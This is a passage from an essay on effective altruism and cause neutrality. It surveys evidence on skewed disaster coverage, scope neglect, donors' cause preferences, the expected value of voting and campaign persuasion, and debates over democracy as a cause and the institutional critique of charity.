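The last figure is very uncertain. The sample had only 38 food shortages, of which about one made the news, and moving the estimate by one standard error changes the ratio to roughly 7,500 or 200,000. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 40,000 and attributes it to droughts, but the table puts droughts at 2,395. The ranking is more reliable than the ratios. Epidemics hardly ever made the news, and most malaria deaths occur outside any outbreak that could be reported.

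By the same method, it takes about 45 disaster deaths in Africa, or about 43 in Asia, to match one in Europe.

More recent coverage is also uneven. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, followed 466 news sources in 123 countries through 3,769 disasters. In the three days after a disaster, foreign coverage rose by an average of 7.4 per cent for earthquakes and 1.3 per cent for storms, with no reliable rise for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. They estimate that German media react to 100 storm deaths in Bangladesh about as they do to 43 in Italy, while Indian media react to 45 in Bangladesh about as they do to 100 in Italy. Journalists seem to favour people with close ties to their own country, so a donor's idea of the world's worst problems depends partly on where she reads the news. The estimates are rough because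 the statistical model explains only about 19 per cent of the variation in coverage.

Attention follows need to some extent. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, ten times as many deaths raised the chances of news coverage and of relief by about 10 percentage points each. Ten times as many people affected raised the chance of relief by about 10 points but the chance of coverage by only 3, so officials took more notice of survivors than the networks did. The study measured whether the government sent aid, not how much it sent or what the aid achieved. For most of the period, a disaster declaration initially let the ambassador spend only up to $25,000. Still, the study is good evidence that publicity brings money, an assumption behind the case against crowded causes.

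### Scope neglect

People can also overlook a problem's size even when they are told the number. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, Exxon paid economists to examine the kind of survey that the government might use to put a price on the damage. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were dying. Some read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

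The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. On average, the group offered the largest number of birds in effect valued each bird at about a ninetieth of what the first group did.

Exxon stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys, and the team excluded 29 per cent of the questionnaires, mostly because people refused to name a price or gave answers that weren't numbers. But the team's parallel survey on oil spills produced a similar result. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, wrote in a 2010 foreword that researchers still find it hard to show that people's answers respond to scale. He called the test demanding because each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can compare options on a shelf.

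People sometimes say they would pay more when the numbers are larger, but the increase is far too small. *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, cites a study of drinking water in which the stated risk of death rose 600-fold and willingness to pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The essay gives two explanations. People may picture one typical victim, such as a single oil-soaked bird, and decide what to pay based on that image. Or they may offer enough to feel they have done their share, an amount that doesn't depend on the number of victims.

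People often hear about causes one at a time, through the news and fundraising letters, and each appeal can seem worth $25 however many people it would help. Psychologists have tried asking people what they would give to help one person before asking what they would give to help many. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche et al., 2023) reports that this method made people more sensitive to numbers in early experiments, but that a later paper found no consistent gain.

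#### Replications

Some well-known findings about donors have not replicated. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that people give more to one identified victim than to victims described by statistics. That would explain the large sum donated for Baby Jessica, who fell into a well in Texas. But when Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024, they found an effect of essentially zero. Heavy news coverage alone might account for these donations.

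The evidence for some other biases seems stronger. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four older studies of inefficient giving with 1,403 Americans. Participants again preferred charities whose overhead costs someone had already paid, by 0.6 of a standard deviation, although overhead is a poor guide to how much good a charity does. Like most experiments on donors, the study recruited from an online panel.

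### Preferring a favourite cause

When people can compare options for the same problem side by side, they mostly pick the one that helps more. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) studied choices between different problems, which is where cause neutrality applies.

In the first study, 126 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far six kinds of choice should rest on personal taste rather than objective measures. Charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above choosing an investment (3.74) or a medical treatment (3.42). Only art scored higher than charity.

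In the next study, 404 people read about Mary, who could give to a charity that feeds five African children for a month per $100, or to one that gives a homeless person in her own community two hours of job training for the same amount. When the story described Mary as attached to local causes, participants tended to think that she should follow her feelings and give locally, even though they also tended to say that the African charity would do more good.

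A third study tested how this attitude affects choices. Berman and colleagues asked 401 people to imagine either donating $250 to a charity or investing it in a stock, and gave them an accurate rating for each of 18 options in categories such as cancer, education and food. Of the investors, 50.3 per cent chose the top-rated stock, but only 32.2 per cent of the donors chose the top-rated charity. Doubts about the ratings don't explain the gap, since participants considered objective ratings slightly more possible for charities than for stocks. But donors' attachments account for only part of their failure to choose the top-rated charity, because about half the investors also passed over the top-rated stock.

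The ratings in that study all lay between 70 and 100, which may have made the options seem similar. In a follow-up with ratings from 0 to 100, the odds of choosing the best option were about 1.5 times as high as with the narrow range, and the gap between donors and investors remained. In other follow-ups, people were more likely to choose the most effective option when all the options served similar causes. Many donors therefore seem to pick a cause by feeling and then look for an effective charity within it, whereas a cause-neutral donor would compare the causes first.

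People expect more neutrality from those who spend other people's money. In a fourth study, 419 participants in Britain took the role of either a donor to a medical centre or its president, and each chose a department to fund. Arthritis research had the best rating (92) and cancer research the worst (74). The odds of choosing a higher-rated department were about twice as high for presidents as for donors. Without ratings, the two groups made similar choices. Another 227 people judged a man who had funded either the best-rated or the worst-rated department. Choosing the worst lowered their opinion of his decision more than twice as much if he was the president than if he was a donor.

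These results show that many people believe giving is properly a matter of taste. A critic of cause neutrality could cite them as evidence for that view, but its popularity doesn't make it true. The same people applied something close to the neutral standard to the president, so by their own reasoning it should also apply to the staff of a foundation or an aid ministry, at least when someone gives them a reliable rating.

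Almost all these choices were hypothetical. Berman and colleagues expect feelings to matter more when the appeals are vivid and the money is real. That is plausible, but people might also study the ratings more carefully when they are giving $250 of their own.

### Underestimating the differences

*The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) finds that preferences and misconceptions both contribute to ineffective giving. For example, people overestimate how much good disaster charities and local charities do, and some still prefer them after learning that they do less good.

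People also badly underestimate how much charities differ in effectiveness. The next table shows four groups' median estimates of how many times more good per dollar the best charity for the world's poorest people does than an average one.

| Group | Number of people | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 168 | 1.5 to 2, depending on the wording |
| People on the University of Oxford campus | 200 | 2 |
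| Effective altruists | 861 | 50 |
| Experts in fields such as health economics and charity evaluation | 45 | 100 |

The Americans also thought the best charity could save a life for $100, about a fortieth of GiveWell's estimate for bed nets in the DRC. So they were too optimistic about charities in general and saw little reason to choose among them. The experts' figure is uncertain, because the question was vague and the researchers found some of the experts through other experts. But a quarter of the experts answered 14 or less, and three-quarters of the Americans answered 4 or less, so the two groups' answers hardly overlap.

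People give more to the best charity when they learn how much more effective it is. In an experiment with 423 Americans, participants could give an imaginary $100 entirely to the most effective charity, or give it $60 and an average charity $40. Among those told that the best charity was 1.5 times as effective as the average one, 38 per cent gave it everything, compared with 56 per cent of those told that it was 100 times as effective. The other 44 per cent still split the money, which at that ratio does nearly two-fifths less good. Both charities fought mosquito-borne infections in an African town. Tests with charities for different causes gave mixed results, so this information may do less to make people neutral between causes than to help them choose well within one.

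#### Bundling a favourite with an effective charity

Lucius Caviola and the psychologist Joshua Greene made use of this preference for splitting in experiments published in 2023, which let donors divide a gift between their favourite charity and a highly effective one recommended by experts. Offering this option raised donations to the effective charities by 76 per cent. Matching the gifts, at a higher rate for donors who gave a larger share to the effective charity, added a further 55 per cent. Their website, Giving Multiplier, raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months.

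A donor who splits her gift between a favourite charity and a more effective one is not cause neutral, but she may do a great deal of good. If the effective charity does 100 times as much good per dollar, an equal split achieves about half of what a neutral donor would by giving it everything, and about 50 times what the favourite would achieve alone. Splitting also avoids a risk that Berman described to the Association for Psychological Science in *The "Warm Glow" of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*. He said that people find it motivating to choose causes that are personal to them, and that they may give less if effectiveness ratings take that away. A neutral adviser who cares about results should therefore consider how much people give as well as where they give it.

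### Party loyalty

Political fit is a poor guide to the size of a problem, because supporters of different parties rank the same country's problems differently. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2024, about six in ten Democrats but only about one in eight Republicans called climate change a top priority for the president and Congress. Immigration was a top priority for about three-quarters of Republicans and four in ten Democrats. Unless the two groups value different things, at least one of them is wrong about how much these problems matter. However, the question was about government priorities, and a voter could sensibly choose climate change while giving her own money to malaria charities.

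The political scientists Michele Margolis and Michael Sances found in *Who Really Gives?* that American liberals and conservatives give about equally, but that liberals give more to secular organisations and conservatives more to religious ones, especially their own congregations. Much of that difference may come from religion rather than party, but either way donors' identity influences which causes they support.

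### Surveys of effective altruists

In Rethink Priorities' surveys of effective altruists, a large majority of respondents place themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. Global poverty and the risks from AI have both ranked high among their causes, and the more involved members tend to give more weight to AI. These respondents are committed in principle to ignoring political fit when they choose causes, so comparing their politics with their priorities is a fair test of whether anyone manages to do so.

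A political leaning doesn't by itself make a group's ranking of causes partial. Neither bed nets nor the welfare of wild fish is a party cause in any country, and a movement that only followed the left's priorities would probably not have chosen them. But a leaning could still affect which options the group considers and how it assesses them. A group with few conservatives may be too quick to believe that a reform favoured by the left would work, and may never think of one favoured by the right. It may also misjudge how the other side will react to a campaign. Such errors should be smallest for causes like malaria, where trials provide data, and largest for political projects, where members have to guess at tractability.

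The best check would be to give left-leaning and right-leaning members the same evidence and see whether they rank causes alike. The movement's own surveys are poorly suited to this. The 861 effective altruists in the table came from 2,601 people who answered a survey advertised through the movement's newsletter, forum and Facebook groups. Only 1,139 of them completed the optional section containing the question, and 278 of those failed a comprehension check or didn't give a number. If 3 per cent of the 861 leaned right, that would be about 26 people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. People who left because they disliked the movement's politics or its choice of causes would rarely see the survey.

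## Evidence on what political work achieves

Statisticians have estimated the chance that one vote decides an election, and political scientists have run dozens of field experiments on campaigning. There is much less evidence about lobbying and defending institutions, the kinds of work at issue in the recent argument over whether effective altruists should treat democracy as a cause of its own.

### The value of a vote

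A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls from the week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the presidency would depend on that state by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if it did. The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, while voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

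These figures change from one election to the next. According to Andrew Gelman's blog (2016), just before the 2016 election the chance of one vote deciding it was 1 in 2 million in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania and 1 in 3 million in Michigan, the three states that then decided the result. In a safe state such as California, the chance is effectively zero.

Other estimates are so small that voting would be pointless everywhere. The philosopher Jason Brennan put the chance of one vote deciding an election the size of the 2004 presidential race at about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. He assumed that every voter independently backs one candidate with the same fixed probability, such as 50.5 per cent. With so many voters, that assumption makes a result very close to 50.5 per cent nearly certain and a tie almost impossible.

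Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) gives a simple proof that a voter's chance of being decisive cannot be astronomically small when the result is uncertain. Let n be the number of voters and p the chance that the underdog wins. If a forecast of the vote share has a single peak, then on at least one side of 50 per cent the probabilities of the possible results never fall as they get closer to a tie. That side has a total probability of at least p, spread over n/2 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as the average of those results, so its probability is at least 2p/n. If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance among a million voters, each voter has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive. In Victoria, Australia, in 1985, about 2.5 million people voted, and control of the state's upper house came down to a single vote in one district.

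Suppose the better presidential candidate would bring benefits worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, or $330 billion in total. That is about 2 per cent of the federal spending expected in 2020 over a four-year term, which 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* put at $17.5 trillion. A 1 in 60 million chance of securing those benefits would have an expected value of $5,500.

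The $5,500 estimate applies only if the voter is certain which candidate is better. If she is 60 per cent confident, she has a 40 per cent chance of helping the worse one, so her vote is worth a fifth as much (0.6 minus 0.4), or $1,100. At 75 per cent confidence it is worth half as much, and at 50 per cent it is worth nothing.

A voter in a close election might doubt her own judgment, since about half the voters disagree with her and have thought about it too. 80,000 Hours replies that most voters know little and many aren't trying to work out which result is best for the world. In one 2014 survey, only 38 per cent of Americans knew that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. In another, 33 per cent thought foreign aid was the largest of several budget items, although it was the smallest, at about 1 per cent of spending.

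This is a good reason for an informed voter to trust her own judgment over the average voter's, but a weaker reason to trust it over that of informed people on the other side. Party loyalty can make informed voters on both sides overconfident. As a check, 80,000 Hours suggests looking at opinion polls in other countries, where people feel the effects of the election but mostly have no stake in its parties.

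### Changing voters' minds

Campaigns try to draw voters' attention to a candidate's strengths or a rival's faults, so experiments on campaigning also test what extra salience can achieve. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled the field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and not others by mail, phone, advertising or a visit. The estimated effects on support for the campaign's candidate or side vary widely by setting.

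| Setting | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign changes the mind of about one voter in 800. The primary figure is imprecise because it comes from only seven estimates, one of which is 42 points.

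Few of the older experiments had precisely measured the effect of conversations with voters, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. In the main experiments, voters first joined what looked like a general online survey. Canvassers then talked to some of them about the candidates and to others about something else, and both groups later reported in the survey whom they supported. In the final two months of the 2016 campaign, the conversations about candidates moved support an average of about a quarter of a percentage point away from the candidates the canvassers backed, with a standard error of one point.

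The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016, so bad canvassing doesn't explain the lack of effect. Opposing campaigns didn't cancel out its work, since they couldn't know which voters had heard which talk. Most of the voters had received no other visit, so they weren't tired of canvassers.

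Kalla and Broockman argue that a campaign can tell voters something new or remind them of something they already care about, but that by the autumn of a general election, news coverage has done both and party labels resolve most of voters' remaining uncertainty. Early contact works for a while because voters haven't yet heard the other side. In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

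A small test in North Carolina fits this explanation well. After talking about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left voters a leaflet on two other contests. The leaflet raised support by about 9 points in a state Supreme Court race with no party labels on the ballot. In the race for governor, the increase was less than 4 points, which could have been chance.

There are a few exceptions in general elections. Campaigns seem able to persuade people when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the other side spends heavily on finding the voters who mind. They also seem able to when they use early experiments to find persuadable groups and then concentrate on them, as Working America did. In a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual targeting. The comparison was not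 randomized, and they warn in the main paper that the exceptions could be flukes.

The experiments measure the effect of one more contact with a voter, not whether a candidate could gain votes by changing her policies or getting better press coverage. But they are discouraging for a donor who plans to pay for advertisements in a presidential race because it gets so much attention.

### The price of an extra vote

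Campaigns do better at getting their existing supporters to vote. Experiments summarised in 2015 put the cost of an extra vote at $30 to $100 for methods that work, such as knocking on doors. 80,000 Hours thinks this estimate is too low for prominent American elections, partly because effects in social science tend to shrink when researchers repeat the work, and partly because those races already attract so much spending. In 2020 the presidential campaigns and their allies had about $30 to spend per voter in the states likely to decide the result, compared with about $3 for Joe Biden's campaign in the Democratic primaries and about $10 for parties in close British and Australian seats. A 2020 paper on television advertising in presidential elections implied a cost of $100 to $1,000 per vote.

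Focus for Democracy's *How We Calculate the Cost of a Vote* gives similar figures for mailing voter registration forms. The group, which advises donors who want Democrats to win, uses randomised trials where it can. It estimates that $1,000 spent on a typical mailing in 2020 registered about 50 people but produced only 7 extra votes, at $142 each. It also expects votes to cost more in salient contests such as presidential elections, and methods to become less effective as more groups adopt them.

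Some of those 7 people vote for the other side. If 60 per cent back the donor's candidate, each extra vote is a net gain of 0.2 votes, so a net vote costs $710.

The case for spending money to gain votes depends on what else the money could do. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death prevented, benefits of $330 billion are worth about 24,000 American lives. Saving that many people through grants at GiveWell's current bar, roughly $11,000 per life, would cost about $265 million. A 1 in 10 million chance of saving them is therefore worth $26, and the average voter's 1 in 60 million chance is worth about $4. On these assumptions, an average American voter who cares equally about everyone does more good by donating $5 than by voting, and spending $142 to gain somebody else's vote is a poor use of money.

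The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States, and they may have the most at stake. 80,000 Hours gives the example of George W. Bush, who is remembered for the Iraq War but also started PEPFAR, a programme that pays for HIV treatment in poor countries and has probably prevented several million deaths. The next table shows the value of one extra net vote in a swing state, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Each value is the donation that would do the same amount of good at GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar.

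| What the better candidate would achieve | Donor is certain who is better | 75% confident | 60% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits worth $1,000 to each American | $26 | $13 | $5 |
| 100,000 fewer deaths abroad | $110 | $55 | $22 |
| 1 million fewer deaths abroad | $1,100 | $550 | $220 |

Every figure would be five times higher at the 2016 odds for Pennsylvania. Spending $100 to $1,000 per additional vote can therefore compete with donating to bed nets, but mainly when the election affects very many people abroad and the donor has good reason to think she knows which candidate would help them.

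PEPFAR also shows how hard it is to know which candidate will do more good. Bush announced the programme in January 2003, so voters choosing between him and Al Gore in 2000 could not have taken it into account. If a president's largest effects come from decisions that nobody discussed during the campaign, 60 per cent confidence may be about right even for a well-informed voter.

### Policies that the parties aren't fighting over

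Someone who wants another programme like PEPFAR can also lobby for it under whichever party wins. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument for this approach in 2007. He compared politics to a tug-of-war in which thousands of people pull on each end and one more makes almost no difference. He advised people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways, towards changes neither side has a position on. Few people will resist such changes, and because few have thought about them, there should be more good ones left to find.

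The persuasion experiments support part of this, since voters were much easier to persuade without party labels. Research on Congress is consistent with this. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators split more sharply along party lines once a president had taken up an issue, even on subjects with little ideological content, such as space science. In 2020 she and James Curry reported that most new federal laws still pass with substantial support from both parties. The decision to spare the President's Malaria Initiative from the cut proposed for 2026 fits that pattern.

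But issues that get little public attention also suit other groups with a strong interest in the result. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in several rich countries and found that managers usually got what they wanted as long as voters weren't paying attention. A charity that lobbies on an obscure regulation may face an industry with far more money and expertise, and its best hope may be to draw public attention to the issue.

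Low-profile political victories can also be easy to undo. In 2018 voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, with 63.5 per cent in favour. The state legislature banned it in 2025. A donor who assumed the reform was permanent would have overestimated its value several times over.

Hanson's advice is also of little use on questions that already divide the parties. There may be no sideways direction on abortion or the level of immigration, although there often is on details such as how quickly officials process visas.

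### When attention opens a window

Some changes are impossible until the public is paying attention. John Kingdon, another political scientist, interviewed officials, lobbyists and congressional staff in Washington in the 1970s and concluded that new policies pass when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and the political mood is favourable at the same time. These moments, which he called policy windows, tend to be short, and they usually benefit people who have already worked on a proposal for years.

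The screwworm outbreak was a window of this kind because officials already knew how to breed and release sterile flies when the public began to pay attention. The aid decisions that Eisensee and Strömberg studied are a smaller example, since television coverage brought help for disasters that officials would otherwise have ignored.

Kingdon's and Hanson's views are compatible if the effect of salience depends on the obstacle. Attention raises the return on effort when a proposal is stuck because nobody in power has time for it, but it usually brings more opponents too when a party or an organised group is blocking the proposal. Much of the useful work happens before a proposal gets attention, when that work takes few resources.

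For example, suppose a group spends $200,000 a year keeping a proposal ready, each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a window, and being ready raises the chance of success in a window by 5 percentage points. The spending then raises the overall chance of success by half a point a year, or 2.5 points per $1 million. In the earlier malaria example, lobbying to protect $370 million of American funding beat bed nets if $1 million raised the chance of success by about 0.9 points. These inputs are invented, but they show why a donor might fund a subject that isn't in the news if she expects it to be.

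#### Same-sex marriage in the United States

The American campaign for same-sex marriage succeeded on an issue that was both prominent and partisan. Foundations pooled grants through the Civil Marriage Collaborative. The Proteus Fund, which housed the Collaborative, reports that the Collaborative and its partners spent $153 million over eleven years. Voters had rejected same-sex marriage in about 30 state ballots before November 2012, when campaigners won all four state votes on the issue. The Supreme Court made it legal nationwide in 2015. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 42 per cent in 2004 to 60 per cent in 2015.

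It is much harder to say how much of this was due to the money. Support had already risen from 27 to 42 per cent in the eight years before the collaborative began, and it was also rising in other rich countries. At GiveWell's current bar, the $153 million would avert about 14,000 deaths, or some 830,000 healthy life-years if each child lives another 60 years. Suppose legal marriage is worth 2 per cent of a healthy year, every year, to each of about ten million gay, lesbian and bisexual American adults. The campaign then did as much good as the malaria grants if it brought nationwide same-sex marriage forward by just over four years. That is possible, but a campaign can achieve all its goals and still do less good per dollar than malaria nets.

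### Democracy as a proposed cause

Effective altruists had discussed protecting democracy for years before many of them considered this urgent. According to the EA Forum's *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, 80,000 Hours rated protecting democracy a "potential highest priority" in June 2022, meaning that closer study might put it among the top problems. Interest grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. The School for Moral Ambition's *You've Heard of the Authoritarian Playbook. It's Time We Got Our Own* cites a 2026 report by the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world. The report listed Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among six countries newly becoming more autocratic.

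Much of the case for political work is that other causes depend on working political institutions. The School for Moral Ambition, which places professionals in charities, took up democracy as a cause after a series of political crises in late 2024, including a declaration of martial law in South Korea. Its staff also argue that weakened institutions obstruct their other work. For example, the European Commission barred groups from using certain grants to lobby EU institutions, which hampered the School's work on food policy. Hause, in *Am I working on the wrong problem?*, calls politics a "master" cause because a working political system makes every other problem easier to solve. He points to cuts in foreign aid and university research under the Trump administration.

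Other causes do depend on politics, as the 2025 aid cuts showed for malaria, but this doesn't determine where a donor should send her next dollar. Every cause also depends on peace and a functioning economy, and few people conclude that everyone should work on those. Hause himself has stayed in animal welfare. He thinks campaigns such as those for cage-free eggs already change systems, and he is glad to avoid the unpleasantness of politics.

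The argument about timing is stronger. Democracies tend to erode in small steps, each with its defenders, and reversing the process gets harder once a government controls the courts and the election rules. If so, anyone who waits until the danger is obvious will act too late. Power for Democracies, a research group that recommends pro-democracy charities to donors, gives a small example in *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities* (February 2026). The group had chosen Hungary as one of seven priority countries, but effectively had to pause work there when new legislation threatened to restrict foreign funding of civil society.

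The usual objection to political work is that many people already do it. In an open letter to other effective altruists, Alene writes that half of American society seems to be trying to save democracy while hardly anyone is helping animals, and she worries that animals will lose some of the few people who help them. One reader replied that effective altruists might mainly be improving how other people's money is spent. Giving Green, for example, recommends climate charities and has directed $56 million in donations, most of it probably from donors who already cared about the climate.

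That reply seems right for some of the work. Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, opened a fund for defending democracy in February 2024 to meet a surge of public interest, before anyone had evaluated the options systematically. The fund supported only German groups, although Effektiv Spenden agreed it was "very unlikely" that money went furthest in Germany. Effektiv Spenden chose by salience, but the fund could still have done good if its donors would otherwise have given to worse political groups, or not at all. The reply doesn't cover the people Alene had in mind, who move their own money or careers from animals to democracy.

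#### What the evaluators found

Nobody has published a credible estimate of the cost-effectiveness of protecting democracy. The School for Moral Ambition commissioned students to compare ways of protecting democracy across Europe, but after five months they had finished only about a tenth of the work. In a map of some 1,500 studies worldwide, fewer than 15 per cent included any cost data. Most covered civic education and voter information, not the courts and watchdogs that would-be autocrats attack. The School paused the project and resumed it only after Power for Democracies had released recommendations.

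Over nine months, Power for Democracies scored countries on importance, threat, tractability and opportunity, reviewed about 35 tactics, and then rated individual organisations. Its researchers found reasonable evidence for nonviolent resistance, lawsuits chosen to set precedents, and campaigns for legal reform, and weaker evidence for training journalists. They first recommended groups doing legal work in Argentina and Turkey, including a Turkish group that defends about 150 journalists a year. But they give no estimate of good done per dollar, and say that little about what works is certain.

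In April 2026 Power for Democracies published a quicker study of threats to that November's US midterm elections. The organisation dropped lawsuits and large voter drives because others were already paying for them, and judged that a few million dollars more would probably change nothing. This reasoning applies the neglectedness test within a crowded cause. The tactics it kept included sending poll monitors and lawyers to contested districts. In a large field experiment in Colombia, a citizen monitoring programme led to more reports of irregularities, and candidates' campaigns that knew about it seemed to cheat less. In Nigeria, a randomised trial found that community campaigns against electoral violence reduced the violence and raised turnout. Researchers haven't shown that either result would carry over to the United States.

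A commenter on the study objected that the method didn't weigh how likely each threat was against how bad it would be. The commenter argued that most of the expected harm comes from unlikely but severe events, which a checklist of past incidents will miss. This criticism is serious because the case for democracy as a leading cause depends on those events. If the danger is only a slightly less fair election, the work probably couldn't compete with malaria prevention.

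A rough calculation can compare donations to protect American democracy with donations to prevent malaria. Suppose that lasting authoritarian rule in the United States would do as much harm as 10 million deaths. Donating $10 million to malaria programs at GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar averts about 900 deaths, so spending it on democracy does more good if it cuts the risk of lasting authoritarian rule by more than 1 in 11,000. Suppose also that each doubling of total spending on the problem cuts the risk by one percentage point. If Americans already spend $1 billion a year on it, another $10 million cuts the risk by about 1 in 7,000 and does more good than the malaria donation. If they already spend $5 billion, it cuts the risk by about 1 in 35,000 and does less good.

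Crowding can therefore reverse the answer, but so can changing the guess of one percentage point, and no study supports that guess over one ten times smaller. The harm figure is just as uncertain. Both are much weaker than estimates of the odds that a single vote decides an election, which can be checked against polls and past elections.

Partisanship makes the estimate even harder. Focus for Democracy measures partisan programmes by net Democratic votes, which makes sense for donors who see Republican victories as the threat but gives the other half of the country a reason to distrust the cause. A nonpartisan drive to raise turnout could help the politician its funders fear, because, as a reader of Power for Democracies' February post pointed out, some of Donald Trump's strongest supporters seldom vote. Poll monitors avoid both problems because they protect voters of either party, and they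 can start work before people agree on which side is the threat.

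## The argument that root causes should come first

Effective altruists who took up democracy as a cause used the movement's method but reached a different conclusion. Other critics make a more basic objection, known as the institutional critique. They argue that effective altruism relieves the symptoms of poverty but neglects the political and economic institutions that cause it.

Most of the critics' texts date from 2015 and 2016, soon after MacAskill published *Doing Good Better*, his introduction to the movement. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of that book, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan complains that he ignores the deep sources of misery, including international trade and finance, debt, war and the exploitation of labour. She thinks the movement leaves the world as it is. She also mentions that, halfway through the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which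 gives cash to poor households.

The philosopher Brian Leiter wrote in *Effective Altruist Philosophers* (2015), a short post on his blog Leiter Reports, that most human misery has systemic causes which charity never addresses, and that "all money and effort should go towards systemic and political reform". Lisa Herzog, in *Can "Effective Altruism" Really Change The World?* (2016), compares effective altruists to diners looking for the best value on a menu. They take institutions as given, she argues, so they can only pay to repair some of the damage. People who act together can change institutions, often from inside the organisations they work for.

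Judith Lichtenberg made a related case in the *New Republic*, and in the *Boston Review* Emily Clough focused on the movement's evidence. The philosopher Crary (2026) continues the critique, objecting that effective altruism relies on the assumptions of standard neoclassical economics.

### Ignoring politics, or being unable to assess it

These texts mix the claim that effective altruists have ignored political change in practice with the claim that their method can't assess it, however hard they try. If only the first claim is true, they can keep their method and fund different things, but the second would mean that cause neutrality itself is flawed.

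When readers pressed Herzog in the comments under *(One of) Effective Altruism's blind spot(s)*, an earlier version of her essay published on Justice Everywhere, she granted that effective altruism is in principle compatible with working for systemic change. By "blind spot" she meant that effective altruists had neglected institutions relative to their importance. Srinivasan also accepts that the movement might in theory end up supporting an anti-capitalist revolution, and she notes that some members had already taken up immigration reform.

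In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the political theorist Iason Gabriel cites estimates that trade protectionism costs the world's poorest countries about $100 billion a year and that illicit financial flows cost them another $25 billion. He says campaigning against these might be the best thing to do, even if the chance of success is small. Yet when he wrote, all but one of the top charities recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can worked on neglected tropical diseases.

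Gabriel suspects that a preference for randomised trials explains the gap. Nobody can randomise a national campaign, and evaluators who are used to trials may come to expect the same proof everywhere. According to Lim's *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Clough adds that trials are bad at detecting unintended effects outside the population or period the researchers had in mind. Both points count against funding only what trials have tested, but cause neutrality doesn't require trials. Even in GiveWell's estimate for bed nets, only one of the five main inputs comes from trials.

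Srinivasan doubts numerical estimates of any kind. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He used the record of similar students to estimate her chance of becoming a Member of Parliament at 1 in 30, and he valued her candidacy at £8 million. Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, when the goal is a society too different from ours to put a value on. She argues that as problems become more political, effective altruists have to rely on common sense like everyone else and have less that is distinctive to offer.

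She is right that the estimates become less reliable. The estimate of what a donation could do for American democracy rested on two guesses, and changing either could reverse the result. But a revolutionary has the same difficulty. Chappell points out that people who think systemic change is a better bet than bed nets have either made some rough comparison, which effective altruists can use too, or have no grounds for their view. He suggests looking to history for evidence. If civil rights activism greatly improved society, we have reason to expect a lot from similar activism today, though any estimate would be highly uncertain.

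### Berkey's reply

The most influential defence comes from Brian Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. He argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If a person's efforts would help bring about a good reform, working on it may well be the best use of her time, because reforms affect so many people. In that case, effective altruism already recommends it. If her efforts would achieve nothing because too few others support the reform, it is unreasonable to ask her to work on it when she could be helping people in urgent need.

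Berkey says his argument leaves open whether effective altruists should put most of their resources into reform. He also argues that they should be open to reforms that are unlikely to succeed but would do enormous good if they did, since they already fund attempts to prevent human extinction that fit this description. But critics who dismiss work on extinction as a fantasy then need to explain why the unlikely reforms they favor are different.

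He also points out, though critics seldom discuss it, that global reforms take a long time, so many of the people who would benefit are not the people who are poor today. Someone who gives up bed nets for a campaign that may succeed in thirty years can't defend the choice as respect for the current poor. This is a good answer to critics who accuse donors of treating poor people as mere recipients. But it gives a neutral donor no reason to prefer nets, since she gives equal weight to people living thirty years from now.

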